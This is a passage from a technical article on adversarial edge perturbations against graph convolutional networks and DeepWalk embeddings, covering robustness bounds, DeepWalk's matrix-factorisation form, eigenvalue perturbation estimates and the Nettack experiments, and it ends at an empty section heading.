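Their companion result for the Laplacian $D - A$ needs more caution because it applies the triangle inequality to squared distances, which don't obey it. The paired term depends on $R(u,v)$, the average of $(x_u - x_v)^2$, and they argue that edges sharing a node reinforce each other whenever both are additions or both are deletions. But if $x_v = -1$, $x_u = 0$ and $x_{v'} = 1$, the paired term is $1 + 1 - 4 = -2$, and the two additions partly cancel. The GCN's filter is a normalised adjacency matrix, so the adjacency result is more relevant, although it leaves out the dilution that normalising causes.

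All these results measure how far the output moves, but a large movement need not change any prediction. In the example, adding $t$–$b$ moves the score of $t$ from 0.469 to 0.648, further into blue. Zhang and colleagues' larger experiment on Cora shows the same thing for one of their models, a variant of the graph isomorphism network (GIN) that adds up neighbours without dividing by degree. Edges chosen by a worst-case criterion moved its output about 17 times as far as 1,000 random changes did, though this varied widely between runs. Even so, these edges left the model more accurate, at 73.8% against 71.8%. Edges chosen with the expected-change formula moved the output further still and cut accuracy to 56.7%.

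When edges change at random, bounds at least rise with the actual change in the output. *Stability of Graph Convolutional Neural Networks* (2023) changed edges at random in 50 synthetic graphs, with probabilities from 0.01 to 0.3, and averaged 1,000 draws at each setting. Both the expected bound and the measured change in the output grew with the probability. An attacker selects a few specific edges, so this result is weak evidence about attacks.

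### Depth and the size of the weights

With several layers and ReLU in between, an exact formula is out of reach. Zhang and colleagues give an upper bound instead. For an $L$-layer GCN with ReLU and $d$ feature columns, it comes to

$$d\,\prod_{j=1}^{L}\lVert W^{(j)}\rVert^2\,\Big((L-1)\,\lVert E\rVert^2\,\mathrm{Tr}(K) + \mathrm{Tr}(EKE^\top)\Big)$$

where $W^{(j)}$ here means the weights of the $j$-th layer and $E$ is the change in the filter of one layer. Each layer uses the changed graph again, so it adds a disturbance of its own and passes on the one from the layer before. The weight matrices can magnify both. If every weight matrix has a norm of 2, each extra layer multiplies the product in front by 4.

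The constants in this bound aren't reliable. One step of the proof bounds the squared length of a sum of two vectors by the sum of their squared lengths, which is false in general because it omits the cross-term. Using the square of the summed lengths fixes the proof, but the depth term then grows with $(L-1)^2$ instead of $L-1$. An earlier worst-case bound that Zhang and colleagues cite for comparison also grows with the square of the depth, so the correction removes the improvement they claim in how the bound scales with depth. The corrected bound still grows with depth and with the norms of the weights.

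It is less clear whether actual GCNs follow the bound as they get deeper. Zhang and colleagues changed 20 edges in synthetic graphs of 100 nodes and measured the effect at each layer of five-layer GCNs, using 200 random draws of the weights. Their method changed the output more than the alternatives at every layer, but by a smaller margin in later layers. They suggest that the bound becomes looser with depth, or that deep GCNs make all node vectors alike (oversmoothing).

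The dependence on weights has led to a defence called GCORN. Abbahaddou (2025), in *Key Principles of Graph Machine Learning*, derives a link between a network's expected robustness and how close its weight matrices are to orthonormal. An orthonormal matrix has a norm of 1, so it doesn't magnify a disturbance. GCORN enforces orthonormality during training, but it is designed to resist changes to node features, not edges.

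Large weights alone don't make a prediction easier to flip. Doubling the last weight matrix of a GCN doubles its raw scores on both the clean and the attacked graph, so each node's predicted class on each graph stays the same. The bound on the squared change in scores becomes four times as large, but the same edge changes flip the same predictions.

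## Theory of how one edge changes a DeepWalk embedding

For a linearised GCN, an attacker can write the score of $t$ as a formula in the edges, change one edge and recompute the score. DeepWalk has no obvious formula of this kind, and adding one edge can affect the sampled walks, the embedding and the classifier.

### Why walks are hard to analyse

Many attacks on neural networks use the gradient, the rate at which the loss changes when each input changes slightly, to rank every possible change at once. Bojchevski and Günnemann point out that an attacker can't do this through DeepWalk's sampled walks, because sampling isn't differentiable. A sampled walk either steps from $t$ to $r$ or it doesn't, so the list of walks contains no quantity to differentiate with respect to $A_{tr}$.

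The other difficulty is that DeepWalk has to learn the embedding again after every change to the graph. If $Z$ is the table of all the node vectors and $\mathcal L$ is DeepWalk's training loss, the attacker's problem is

$$\max_{A'}\ \mathcal L(A', Z^*)\quad\text{where}\quad Z^* = \arg\min_Z \mathcal L(A', Z)$$

with $A'$ limited to the budget. The attacker wants a graph on which even the best embedding is poor, so each candidate graph requires its own minimisation. Cora-ML has about 3.9 million pairs of nodes. With Perozzi and colleagues' main settings, a single training run on it would use about 225,000 walks, so testing every pair by retraining isn't practical.

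Partly for these reasons, the theory for DeepWalk is less developed than for GCNs. *A Systematic Evaluation of Node Embedding Robustness* (2022), which compared nine unsupervised embedding methods, still described their robustness as "poorly understood".

### DeepWalk as matrix factorisation

Qiu, Dong and colleagues (2017), in *Network Embedding as Matrix Factorization*, found a way around the sampling. They proved that, under certain assumptions, training DeepWalk amounts to factorising the matrix $\log M$, where

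$$M = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(G)}{T\,b}\left(\sum_{r=1}^{T}P^r\right)D^{-1}$$

and the logarithm applies to each entry separately. The symbols are:

- $D$ is the diagonal matrix of degrees, without self-loops.
- $P = D^{-1}A$ holds the step probabilities of a random walk. $P_{ij}$ is $1/d_i$ if $i$ and $j$ share an edge and 0 otherwise.
- $P^r$ is the $r$-th power of $P$, and its entry $(i,j)$ is the probability that a walk from $i$ is at $j$ after $r$ steps.
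- $\mathrm{vol}(G)$, the volume, is the sum of all degrees, which is twice the number of edges.
- $T$ is the window size, the largest distance along a walk at which two nodes count as context for each other.
- $b$ is the number of negative samples (unrelated to node $b$ in the example). For each node–context pair from the walks, training also uses $b$ random pairs as counterexamples.

The proof starts from a result by Levy and Goldberg about word vectors. Let $z_{ij}$ be the dot product of the vector of node $i$ and the context vector of node $j$. Each time the pair appears in the walks, training pushes $z_{ij}$ up, and each time it turns up among the random pairs, training pushes it down. If the vectors have enough dimensions for every $z_{ij}$ to settle independently, the two forces balance when

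$$e^{z_{ij}} = \frac{\#(i,j)\;|\mathcal D|}{b\;\#(i)\;\#(j)}$$

Here $\#(i,j)$ is how often the pair occurs, $\#(i)$ and $\#(j)$ are how often each node occurs in a pair, and $|\mathcal D|$ is the number of pairs. Qiu and colleagues' contribution was to work out these counts for a graph. On long walks, node $i$ takes up a share $d_i/\mathrm{vol}(G)$ of all positions, and the pair $(i,j)$ takes up that share multiplied by the average of $(P^r)_{ij}$ over the window. Dividing one by the other gives

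$$M_{ij} = \frac{1}{b}\cdot\frac{\tfrac1T\sum_{r=1}^{T}(P^r)_{ij}}{d_j/\mathrm{vol}(G)}$$

The numerator is how often a walk from $i$ is at $j$ within $T$ steps, and the denominator is how often a long walk is at $j$ regardless of where it began. With $b=1$, $M_{ij}$ is 1 when a walk from $i$ is at $j$ exactly as often as expected by chance.

Most pairs of nodes in a large graph are too far apart to appear in the same window of a random walk, so $M_{ij}=0$ and the logarithm is minus infinity. Qiu and colleagues avoid this in NetMF, their own embedding method, by replacing every entry below 1 with 1 and factorising $\log(\max(M,1))$. This clipping is a practical addition, since the theorem gives only $\log M$. Bojchevski and Günnemann use the clipped matrix as their model of DeepWalk.

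The theorem also assumes an undirected, connected and non-bipartite graph (in a bipartite graph, every edge joins one of two groups to the other, so a walk alternates between them forever). It lets the walk length go to infinity and assumes training with negative sampling, whereas Perozzi and colleagues used hierarchical softmax. Qiu and colleagues report that NetMF achieves relative improvements of up to 50% over DeepWalk and LINE, a related method. Factorising the matrix therefore doesn't give the same embedding as training on walks, and the matrix is only an approximate model of DeepWalk.

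### The six-node example with DeepWalk

Suppose the graph has edges $t$–$a$, $a$–$b$, $a$–$c$, $b$–$c$ and $r$–$s$, the window size is $T=2$, and $b=1$. The graph's volume is 10, so the factor in front of $M$ is $10/2 = 5$.

A walk from $t$ has to go to $a$ first, so $P_{ta} = 1$. From $a$ it goes to $t$, $b$ or $c$, so it can't be at $a$ after two steps and $(P^2)_{ta}=0$. Node $a$ has degree 3, which gives

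$$M_{ta} = 5\times\frac{1+0}{3} = 1.667,\qquad \log 1.667 = 0.511$$

No walk from $t$ reaches $r$ or $s$, so both entries of $M$ are 0 and clipping turns their logarithms into 0.

Now add $t$–$r$. The volume rises to 12, the factor to 6, and the degrees of $t$ and $r$ to 2. Half of the walks leaving $t$ now go to $r$ instead of $a$:

- For $a$, $P_{ta}=1/2$ and $(P^2)_{ta}=0$, so $M_{ta} = 6\times\frac{1/2}{3} = 1$ and the logarithm is 0.
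- For $r$, $P_{tr}=1/2$ and $(P^2)_{tr}=0$, so $M_{tr} = 6\times\frac{1/2}{2} = 1.5$ and the logarithm is 0.405.
- For $s$, the walk needs two steps. It goes to $r$ with probability 1/2 and then to $s$ with probability 1/2, so $M_{ts} = 6\times\frac{1/4}{1} = 1.5$ and the logarithm is again 0.405.

The whole row for $t$ is:

| Node | $M$ before | Log entry before | $M$ after | Log entry after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
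| $t$ | 1.667 | 0.511 | 1.25 | 0.223 |
| $a$ | 1.667 | 0.511 | 1 | 0 |
| $b$, $c$ | 0.833 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| $r$ | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.405 |
| $s$ | 0 | 0 | 1.5 | 0.405 |

A walk from $t$ is still as likely to step to $a$ as to $r$. But $a$ has more edges, so walks visit it more often overall, and after the change $t$ and $a$ appear together in walks no more often than they would by chance. DeepWalk's matrix no longer shows an association between $t$ and its blue neighbour, but it does show one between $t$ and each of the two red nodes.

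The original graph does not meet the theorem's assumptions because it is disconnected and one of its parts, the pair $r$–$s$, is bipartite. The formula corresponds to starting walks at nodes in proportion to their degree. DeepWalk starts the same number of walks at every node, so with long walks the entry for $t$ and $a$ would be $\log 2 = 0.693$ instead of 0.511, but the entries for $r$ and $s$ would still be 0. After the change, the graph is connected and contains a triangle, so it meets the assumptions.

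To get an embedding, factorise the matrix with the singular value decomposition (SVD). This splits a matrix into separate patterns, each with a singular value that measures its strength. Keeping the $K$ strongest patterns gives each node a vector of $K$ numbers. With $K=2$, one axis in the example belongs to a group of blue nodes and the other to a group of red nodes:

| Node | Before (blue axis, red axis) | After (blue axis, red axis) |
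|---|---|---|
| $t$ | (0.66, 0) | (0, 0.41) |
| $a$ | (0.56, 0) | (0.47, 0) |
| $b$, $c$ | (0.32, 0) | (0.70, 0) |
| $r$ | (0, 1.27) | (0, 0.95) |
| $s$ | (0, 1.27) | (0, 1.07) |

Node $t$ moves from one axis to the other because, after the change, every entry that links $t$, $r$ or $s$ to a blue node is zero. Its predicted class still depends on the classifier. The line that leaves the widest gap between the blue nodes $a$, $b$, $c$ and the red nodes $r$, $s$ puts $t$ on the red side, but only narrowly, because the vector for $t$ is short. A logistic regression with strong regularisation could produce a different line.

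Extra edges protect the target here too. Suppose $t$ also has edges to $b$ and $c$ before the attacker adds $t$–$r$. A quarter of the walks leaving $t$ then go to $r$. Both $M_{tr}$ and $M_{ts}$ equal exactly 1, so their log entries stay at 0, while the entries for the three blue neighbours are 0.105 each. The new edge weakens the old associations but creates no recorded association with red.

If the attacker instead uses the influencer edge $a$–$r$ on the original graph, the row for $t$ keeps its positive entry for $a$, now 0.405, and has no positive entry for the red nodes. The entry for $a$ and $r$ is also below the threshold. This result depends on the graph being tiny. In Cora-ML the volume is 15,962, and Bojchevski and Günnemann used $T=5$ and $b=5$. One edge between two nodes of degree 6 contributes $15{,}962/(25\times36)$, or 17.7, to $M$, and a two-step route through another such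 node contributes about 3. Both are above 1, so in real graphs changes at a neighbour do affect a node's row.

### How the matrix compares with a GCN's weights

For $T=2$, an entry of $M$ looks much like an entry of the two-layer GCN's $\hat A^2$:

$$M_{tv} = \frac{\mathrm{vol}(G)}{2b}\;\frac{1}{d_t\,d_v}\left(A_{tv}+\sum_k\frac{A_{tk}A_{kv}}{d_k}\right)$$

Both methods add up the routes from $t$ to $v$ and divide the contribution of a two-step route by the degree of its middle node. The GCN also divides by the square roots of the two end degrees, while DeepWalk divides by the full end degrees and then takes a logarithm. Because the logarithm turns division into subtraction, raising the target's degree from $d$ to $d+1$ subtracts the same amount, $\log\frac{d+1}{d}$, from every entry in its row that stays above the threshold. This amount is 0.693 if the target had one edge and 0.095 if it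 had ten. In the example, $t$'s entry for $a$ loses 0.693 because $t$'s degree doubles and gains 0.182 because the volume rises, a net drop of 0.511.

A node's degree thus shifts its entire row, so the embedding can easily encode the degree. This fits a claim in *Robustness of shallow graph embedding methods for community detection* (2024) that DeepWalk tends to encode degree as a dominant feature. In that paper's experiments, DeepWalk was less stable under edge changes than node2vec, a variant with biased walks. The experiments measured how well the embeddings recovered communities, not how well they classified nodes.

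### The loss as discarded singular values

Bojchevski and Günnemann use the factorisation to remove the inner minimisation from the attacker's problem. The SVD gives the best possible approximation of a matrix by $K$ patterns, and the error comes entirely from the patterns it leaves out. If $\sigma_1\ge\sigma_2\ge\dots$ are the singular values of $\log(\max(M,1))$, the loss of the best embedding is

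$$\mathcal L = \sqrt{\sum_{p>K}\sigma_p^2}$$

An attacker can now calculate the quality of the relearned embedding without sampling walks or training vectors. In the general attack, which targets the embedding as a whole, the attacker tries to make the discarded part as large as possible.

However, this loss doesn't measure whether any particular node is misclassified. In the example with $K=2$, the discarded singular values give a loss of 0.785. Adding the edge $t$–$r$ moves $t$ to the red side but lowers the loss to 0.571, because two patterns now describe the graph better than before. An attacker who maximised the loss would therefore reject this edge. So for a single target, Bojchevski and Günnemann estimate how the target's own vector changes.

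### Eigenvalue perturbation

Calculating a new SVD for every candidate edge is still slow. Bojchevski and Günnemann avoid it with perturbation theory, which estimates how the eigenvalues of a matrix respond to a small change. They start from the generalised eigenproblem

$$A u = \lambda D u$$

Each solution $u$ assigns one number to each node. Dividing the equation by the degrees gives $Pu = \lambda u$, so applying the random walk matrix $P$, which averages $u$ over each node's neighbours, multiplies $u$ by $\lambda$. The eigenvalues lie between −1 and 1. When $\lambda$ is near 1, $u$ barely varies between neighbours; for example, it may be positive in one community and negative in another.

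Collect the eigenvectors in a matrix $U$, scaled so that $u^\top D u = 1$ for each, and the eigenvalues in a diagonal matrix $\Lambda$. Then

$$\left(\sum_{r=1}^{T}P^r\right)D^{-1} = U\left(\sum_{r=1}^{T}\Lambda^r\right)U^\top$$

so the eigenvalues and eigenvectors of this one problem determine $M$ for any window size.

Now flip the edge between $i$ and $j$, and let $w$ be +1 for an addition and −1 for a removal. This changes $A$ in two entries and $D$ in two, and everything else stays as it was. Write out the eigenproblem for the new graph, drop every product of two small changes, and multiply from the left by $u^\top$. The terms containing the change in $u$ cancel because $u^\top(A-\lambda D)=0$, which leaves

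$$\Delta\lambda \approx u^\top(\Delta A - \lambda\,\Delta D)\,u = w\left(2u_iu_j - \lambda(u_i^2+u_j^2)\right)$$

The first term comes from the edge itself and the second from the resulting change in the degrees of its endpoints. The estimate needs only the two numbers $u_i$ and $u_j$, however large the graph is. This simplicity depends on the choice of eigenproblem. In the normalised matrix $D^{-1/2}AD^{-1/2}$, a new edge at $i$ also rescales every existing entry in row $i$, so the matrix changes by more than a few added numbers.

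When $\lambda$ is close to 1, adding an edge between nodes $i$ and $j$ changes $\lambda$ by about $-(u_i-u_j)^2$, so the edges that weaken a community pattern most are those that connect nodes on opposite sides of it. When $\lambda$ is close to 0, the change is about $2u_iu_j$, which is positive if $u_i$ and $u_j$ have the same sign and negative if they have opposite signs.

In the six-node graph, the pattern that separates the two parts has $\lambda=1$. Its value is 0.158 at $t$, $a$, $b$ and $c$ and −0.632 at $r$ and $s$. For the edge $t$–$r$, the formula gives a change of $-(0.158+0.632)^2 = -0.625$, so the estimated new eigenvalue is 0.375. The exact one is 0.804. The formula gets the direction right but makes the drop about three times too large, because one extra edge is a large change in a graph with five edges. It is a much smaller change in Cora-ML, which has nearly 8,000 edges.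 Bojchevski and Günnemann compared their estimates with the exact eigenvalues for 5,000 random flips on Cora-ML, and the errors were several orders of magnitude smaller than the eigenvalues.

The eigenvalues don't directly give the singular values needed for the loss, because the columns of $U$ aren't orthonormal. The loss is therefore estimated from an upper bound. Each singular value of $\left(\sum_r P^r\right)D^{-1}$ is at most the matching value of $\left|\sum_r\lambda^r\right|$, sorted by size, divided by the smallest degree in the graph. The gap between the bound and the true value differs from graph to graph, though the paper describes it as relatively small overall. To add edges, the method scores a random sample of 20,000 absent edges, about 0.5% of the pairs in Cora-ML, and chooses the ones with the highest estimated loss.

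For an attack on a single node, Bojchevski and Günnemann also estimate the change in each eigenvector. The flipped edge disturbs the equation $Au=\lambda Du$, mostly at $i$ and $j$. Multiplying this disturbance by a matrix called a pseudo-inverse gives the estimated change at every node. The pseudo-inverse takes a lot of computation, but it doesn't depend on which edge the attacker flips, so it is calculated only once per eigenvector. The attacker passes the resulting estimate of the target's new embedding vector to a classifier trained on the clean embedding, and selects the edges that give the smallest classification margin. In their experiments, Bojchevski and Günnemann considered only edges at the target and averaged the margin over ten classifiers. They then retrained DeepWalk on the changed graph to measure the actual effect.

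### How well the approximations track the loss

The closed-form loss leaves out the logarithm because no known method relates the eigenvalues of $M$ to the singular values of $\log(\max(M,1))$. Bojchevski and Günnemann tested whether this matters by calculating the true loss, which includes the logarithm, for 20,000 random candidate flips on Cora-ML. With $K=32$, the correlation between the closed-form loss and the true loss was 0.90.

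Bojchevski and Günnemann also tried a gradient-based version that keeps the logarithm, but its correlation with the true loss was only 0.11. By squared correlation, the closed form accounts for 81% of the variance in the true loss and the gradient version for about 1%. They explain that a gradient describes a tiny change in an edge's weight, while an attacker has to add or remove the whole edge. The clipping may make this worse. In the example, an edge $t$–$r$ with a weight of 0.001 would leave $M_{tr}$ far below 1, so the clipped entry wouldn't change, although the full edge raises it to 0.405.

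Sun, Tang and colleagues (2018), in *Data Poisoning Attack against Unsupervised Node Embedding Methods*, ran into a similar problem with their own gradient attack. Their factorisation fits only the non-zero entries, so absent edges would have had no gradient, and they gave each one a starting weight of 0.001. They kept the logarithm but treated the volume and the degrees as constant, which can cause large errors at low-degree nodes. In the example, using the old degrees and volume after adding $t$–$r$ would miss the dilution of the association between $t$ and $a$, leaving their log entry at 0.511 instead of lowering it to 0. It would also exaggerate the new association between $t$ and $r$, putting their log entry at 1.609 instead of 0.405.

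Even so, the edges Sun and colleagues selected fit the eigenvalue formula. They attacked DeepWalk on a network of 1,000 co-authors, half from machine learning and data mining and half from computer security, to worsen its predictions of missing links. Of the 40 highest-ranked edges that their attack added, 39 joined the two fields. About half of randomly added edges would have done so.

The high correlation of 0.90 describes random candidates, but an attacker uses only the few with the highest scores, where the errors could be larger. The closed form also omits the logarithm, so it misstates the relative size of changes. It treats an increase from 0 to 17.7 in $M$ the same as one from 100 to 117.7, but after clipping and taking the logarithm, the first adds 2.87 and the second only 0.16. DeepWalk's matrix therefore changes far more when two previously unrelated nodes become associated than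 when an existing association strengthens by the same amount in $M$.

How well an embedding works without the logarithm seems to depend on the setting. In *InfiniteWalk*, Chanpuriya and Musco (2020) studied what happens to DeepWalk's matrix as the window grows without limit. Factorising the limiting matrix without a logarithm gave poor classification on all three of their networks. Applying a suitably scaled logarithm to each entry first gave results competitive with DeepWalk. Embeddings from a related matrix, with every entry replaced by 0 or 1 according to a threshold, were often competitive too. They conclude that the nonlinearity is DeepWalk's main advance over older methods that use eigenvectors directly.

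Bojchevski and Günnemann, by contrast, report that their simplified embedding, which uses $U\sum_r\Lambda^r$ and no logarithm, performed about as well as the standard one. The two findings don't necessarily conflict, because the experiments differed. Bojchevski and Günnemann used a window of 5 on two citation networks and a blog network, with one class per node. Chanpuriya and Musco used an infinite window on networks with 39 to 50 labels, where a node can have several. But Chanpuriya and Musco's result is a reason not to assume that the closed form would work as well on other kinds of graph.

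### Graph filters as a common account

The two methods have enough in common that Chang, Rong and colleagues (2020), in *A Restricted Black-Box Adversarial Framework Towards Attacking Graph Embedding Models*, describe both with one equation:

$$X' = \sigma(H X \Theta)$$

The graph filter $H$ smooths the input $X$ over neighbourhoods. A parameter matrix $\Theta$ and a function $\sigma$ then turn the result into the output. For a GCN, $X$ holds the node features and $\Theta$ holds the learned weights. For DeepWalk, $H$ is the average of $P, P^2,\dots,P^T$, and $\sigma$ is the logarithm.

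Both filters act on the same eigenvalues $\lambda$ that appear in the perturbation formula. In Chang and colleagues' version of the two-layer GCN, a pattern with eigenvalue $\lambda$ is multiplied by $(1+\lambda)^2$, and in DeepWalk by the average of $\lambda,\dots,\lambda^T$. Scaled so that the pattern with $\lambda=1$ keeps its full strength, the multipliers are:

| Eigenvalue $\lambda$ | Two-layer GCN | DeepWalk, $T=10$ |
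|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.9 | 0.90 | 0.59 |
| 0.5 | 0.56 | 0.10 |
| 0 | 0.25 | 0 |
| −0.5 | 0.06 | −0.03 |

Both methods favour patterns that vary little between neighbours, so homophily helps them and an edge between classes harms them. DeepWalk is much more selective than the graph convolutional network at this window size. Qiu and colleagues found that DeepWalk's preference for large positive eigenvalues gets stronger as the window grows.

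Chang and colleagues use this account to build GF-Attack, which needs the edges and features but no labels or predictions. It chooses edges that increase the part of the filtered signal that a low-rank approximation would discard:

$$\sum_{i>k}\lambda_i'^2\;\cdot\;\sum_{i>k}\lVert u_i^\top X\rVert^2$$

Here $\lambda_i'$ are the filter's eigenvalues after the change, $u_i$ are its eigenvectors, and $k$ is the number of patterns the approximation keeps. With one changed edge per target, the attack lowered accuracy on Cora by 7.1 points for a GCN and 5.3 for DeepWalk, while random changes lowered it by about 2 points for both. The common account therefore has some predictive value. But in the same test, Bojchevski and Günnemann's attack, which was designed for DeepWalk, lowered accuracy more for DeepWalk (6.3 points) and less for the GCN (3.6), so the differences between the methods matter too.

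Unlike a GCN, DeepWalk takes no node features as input, so Chang and colleagues set $X$ to the identity matrix divided by $b$, which identifies each node but carries no information about its class. The second sum in their formula is then the same for every graph with the same number of nodes, so only the eigenvalues matter. In a GCN, the features are evidence that an attacker can't remove by changing edges. When $t$ has a blue feature of its own, adding the edge $t$–$r$ doesn't flip the GCN's prediction, but the feature has no effect on DeepWalk's embedding.

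GF-Attack may make little use of the features even against a GCN. For each candidate edge, the published algorithm updates the eigenvalues but not the eigenvectors. If the eigenvectors don't change, the second sum is the same for every candidate and can't affect which edge the attack chooses. The formula also has no term for the target's class or margin, so it can't be used to explain why one prediction flips and another doesn't.

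The two methods also differ in their nonlinear step. Removing ReLU from a two-layer GCN barely changed its accuracy on Cora, so a linear filter describes most of what the model does. In DeepWalk, the logarithm comes after the filter, and Chanpuriya and Musco's results suggest that it can be essential to the embedding's quality. Chang and colleagues' attack and the closed-form loss both omit the logarithm.

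The account fits DeepWalk least well in its treatment of training. Chang and colleagues assume an evasion attack, which suits a GCN because its weight matrices can stay fixed while the edges change. But for DeepWalk they set $\Theta = \mathrm{vol}(G)D^{-1}$, which depends on the graph's volume and degrees. Adding the edge $t$–$r$ changes the volume from 10 to 12 and doubles the degrees of $t$ and $r$, so these parameters can't stay fixed when an edge changes. Chang, Rong and colleagues (2021) extended the work in *Adversarial Attack Framework on Graph Embedding Models with Limited Knowledge*, where they also tested their attack with retraining but left the theory of that case to future work.

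Relearning the embedding also moves nodes that the attacker didn't target. In the example's two-dimensional embedding, $a$, $b$, $c$, $r$ and $s$ all get new vectors when the attacker adds $t$–$r$, so the classifier has to learn a new boundary between the classes. A GCN with fixed weights keeps its old boundary, and only nodes near the changed edge get new scores. Bojchevski and Günnemann's eigenvector estimate covers the movement of every node, but they choose edges using a classifier trained on the clean embedding. They suggest adding classifier retraining as a third level of the optimisation problem, but leave this to future work.

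## Experiments that attack one node at a time

The linearised GCN and the matrix form of DeepWalk only predict which edges will do the most damage. To test the prediction, researchers pick a target node, change those edges, run the actual model and check the target's class. Newer papers still commonly use Nettack, which Zügner and colleagues published in 2018, as a baseline.

### How Nettack chooses its changes

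Nettack plans its changes on a linearised GCN and relies on them carrying over to the real model. For one target it works as follows:

1. Train the linear surrogate model on the clean graph and keep its weights.
2. List the permitted changes. Each one adds or removes an edge, or adds or removes an entry in a node's features, such as a word in a paper.
3. Score every change by its result in the surrogate: the score of the target's best wrong class minus the score of its correct class.
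4. Make the change with the highest score. Then go back to step 2 with the changed graph, until the budget runs out.

This procedure is greedy. It makes the best single change at each step and never reconsiders an earlier one. It can miss two edge changes that only work together, so a failed attack doesn't prove that the target is safe.

Zügner and colleagues also wanted the changes to be hard to notice. People can inspect a doctored image by eye, but not a graph with thousands of nodes, so Nettack uses a statistical test on the degrees. In many real networks, the share of nodes with degree $d$ is roughly proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$, a pattern called a power law. Nettack estimates $\alpha$ with

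$$\alpha \approx 1 + n\left(\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right)^{-1}$$

where the sum runs over the $n$ nodes whose degree is at least a chosen minimum $d_{\min}$. It does this for the clean graph, for the changed graph and for the degrees of both graphs pooled together. The test statistic is

$$\Lambda = 2\left(\ell_{\text{clean}} + \ell_{\text{changed}} - \ell_{\text{pooled}}\right)$$

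where each $\ell$ is the log-likelihood of a set of degrees under its own fitted power law. If a single power law describes both graphs about as well as two separate ones, $\Lambda$ is close to zero. Nettack permits a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below 0.004. This is a strict limit, since even two samples from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time. (The log-likelihood printed in the paper has a plus sign where a power law requires a minus, so the percentage describes the intended test and not strictly the printed formula.)

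However, the test uses only the overall list of degrees. Increasing a target's edges from one to four hardly affects a list of 2,810 numbers, and if the target's degree is below $d_{\min}$ both before and after, the test excludes it completely. "Unnoticeable" therefore means that the graph as a whole has a similar degree distribution, though the target's own neighbourhood may look very different. For features, Nettack adds a word to a paper only if the word tends to occur alongside words the paper already contains. The attack still succeeded on the surrogate under both restrictions.

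### Results for the GCN, Column Networks and DeepWalk

Zügner and colleagues used five random splits of each graph. In each split, 20% of the nodes had labels, half of them for training and half for deciding when to stop training. They picked 40 targets from the test nodes that the surrogate classified correctly: the 10 with the highest margins, the 10 with the lowest margins and 20 at random. A target with $d$ edges got a budget of $d+2$ changes. After each attack, they trained the real model on the changed graph, so the main results are for poisoning.

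The experiments covered the GCN, DeepWalk and Column Networks, a neural network that, like the GCN, passes information between neighbours. The table gives the share of targets on Cora-ML that each model classified correctly.

| Attack | GCN | Column Networks | DeepWalk |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0.84 | 0.82 |
| Nettack, direct | 0.01 | 0.17 | 0.02 |
| Gradient, direct | 0.03 | 0.18 | 0.10 |
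| Random, direct | 0.61 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| Nettack, influencer | 0.67 | 0.68 | 0.59 |

The shares in the top row are below 1 because only the surrogate classified all the targets correctly. A different model, or a GCN trained from new starting weights, misclassifies some of them even on the clean graph.

The random attack connects the target to randomly chosen nodes of other classes. It lowers the share of targets that the GCN classifies correctly by 29 points, compared with 89 for Nettack, so adding edges to other classes accounts for about a third of the damage. The rest depends on which changes the attacker picks. The gradient attack, which adapts a method for images, does nearly as well as Nettack against the GCN. Zügner and colleagues attribute its lower success to the same problem that affects gradients for DeepWalk. In some of their examples, the gradient had the wrong sign.

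The attacks on the GCN could also change features, so the fall from 0.90 to 0.01 isn't purely the result of changing edges. On the surrogate, changing only edges did more damage than changing only features, and changing both did the most. DeepWalk doesn't use features, so Zügner and colleagues attacked it with edge changes alone. Its fall from 0.82 to 0.02 is therefore better evidence of the effect of changing edges, even though Nettack chose those changes using a model of a GCN.

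After the attack, Column Networks still classified 17% of the target nodes correctly on Cora-ML, 20% on Citeseer and 47% on PolBlogs, while the GCN classified at most 6% correctly on any of the three graphs. Column Networks may be more robust, or changes chosen using a linearised GCN may simply be less effective against them. An attack designed for Column Networks would be needed to distinguish these explanations.

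### Influencer attacks and partial knowledge

For the influencer attacks, Zügner and colleagues picked five random nodes from the target's neighbourhood and let Nettack change only those nodes. The GCN still classified 67% of the targets on Cora-ML correctly, compared with 1% after a direct attack. Influencer attacks are also weaker than direct attacks in the six-node example.

On Cora-ML, carefully chosen changes at the target's neighbours did less damage than random edges added at the target. The share of targets still classified correctly was 0.67 after the neighbour changes and 0.61 after the random edges for the GCN, 0.68 and 0.52 for Column Networks, and 0.59 and 0.46 for DeepWalk. With only 200 targets, the difference for the GCN could be chance, but the other two are too large to be. Being able to change the target directly seems to matter more to an attacker than choosing edges well.

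The results on PolBlogs are more mixed. Influencer attacks lowered the GCN's share only from 0.93 to 0.86, which fits the graph's high average degree. But DeepWalk's share rose from 0.63 on the clean graph to 0.91 after the influencer attack. Zügner and colleagues don't explain this, and an attack shouldn't improve a model by 28 points, so DeepWalk's results on PolBlogs warrant some caution.

In all these attacks, the attacker can see the whole graph. Zügner and colleagues also tested Nettack with only part of Cora-ML, starting from the target's neighbours and adding more distant nodes until the part reached the desired size. They trained Nettack's surrogate on this part and chose the changes within it, then trained the GCN on the full graph with those changes. Direct attacks still did substantial damage when Nettack had only 10% of the graph, or about 280 nodes. Influencer attacks needed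 about 75% of the graph and more changes. Hiding most of the graph would therefore give little protection against someone who can add edges at the target.

### Budgets larger than the neighbourhood

Zügner and colleagues set the budget at $d+2$ because nodes with many edges are harder to attack. They also reported the GCN's results by degree. The budgets in this table follow from the rule:

| Target's edges | Budget | Correct before | Correct after |
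|---|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 3–7 | 0.878 | 0.003 |
| 6–10 | 8–12 | 0.823 | 0.009 |
| 11–20 | 13–22 | 1.0 | 0.014 |
| 21–100 | 23–102 | 1.0 | 0.036 |
| Over 100 | Over 102 | 1.0 | 0.05 |

High-degree targets look almost as fragile as low-degree ones only because the attacker is allowed many more changes against them. The table doesn't show that a handful of changes could cause a node with 100 edges to be misclassified.

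The budget of $d+2$ edge changes is large even for a node with few edges. The sum for a node with $d$ edges has $d+1$ inputs, including the node itself. An attacker who adds $d+2$ edges supplies more than half of the inputs to the new sum, which could be enough to control even their median. The attacker could also delete all the original edges and add two new ones, so that the target has only neighbours the attacker chose. A classifier that uses neighbours at all should change its prediction in many such cases, and it is debatable whether the new prediction is a mistake.

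The attack often needs less than its full budget. On the surrogate, the average loss passed the point of misclassification after about three changes to edges and features. But this average doesn't show how many targets would flip after a single change, and it was measured on the surrogate rather than the real GCN.

### Testing every single edge

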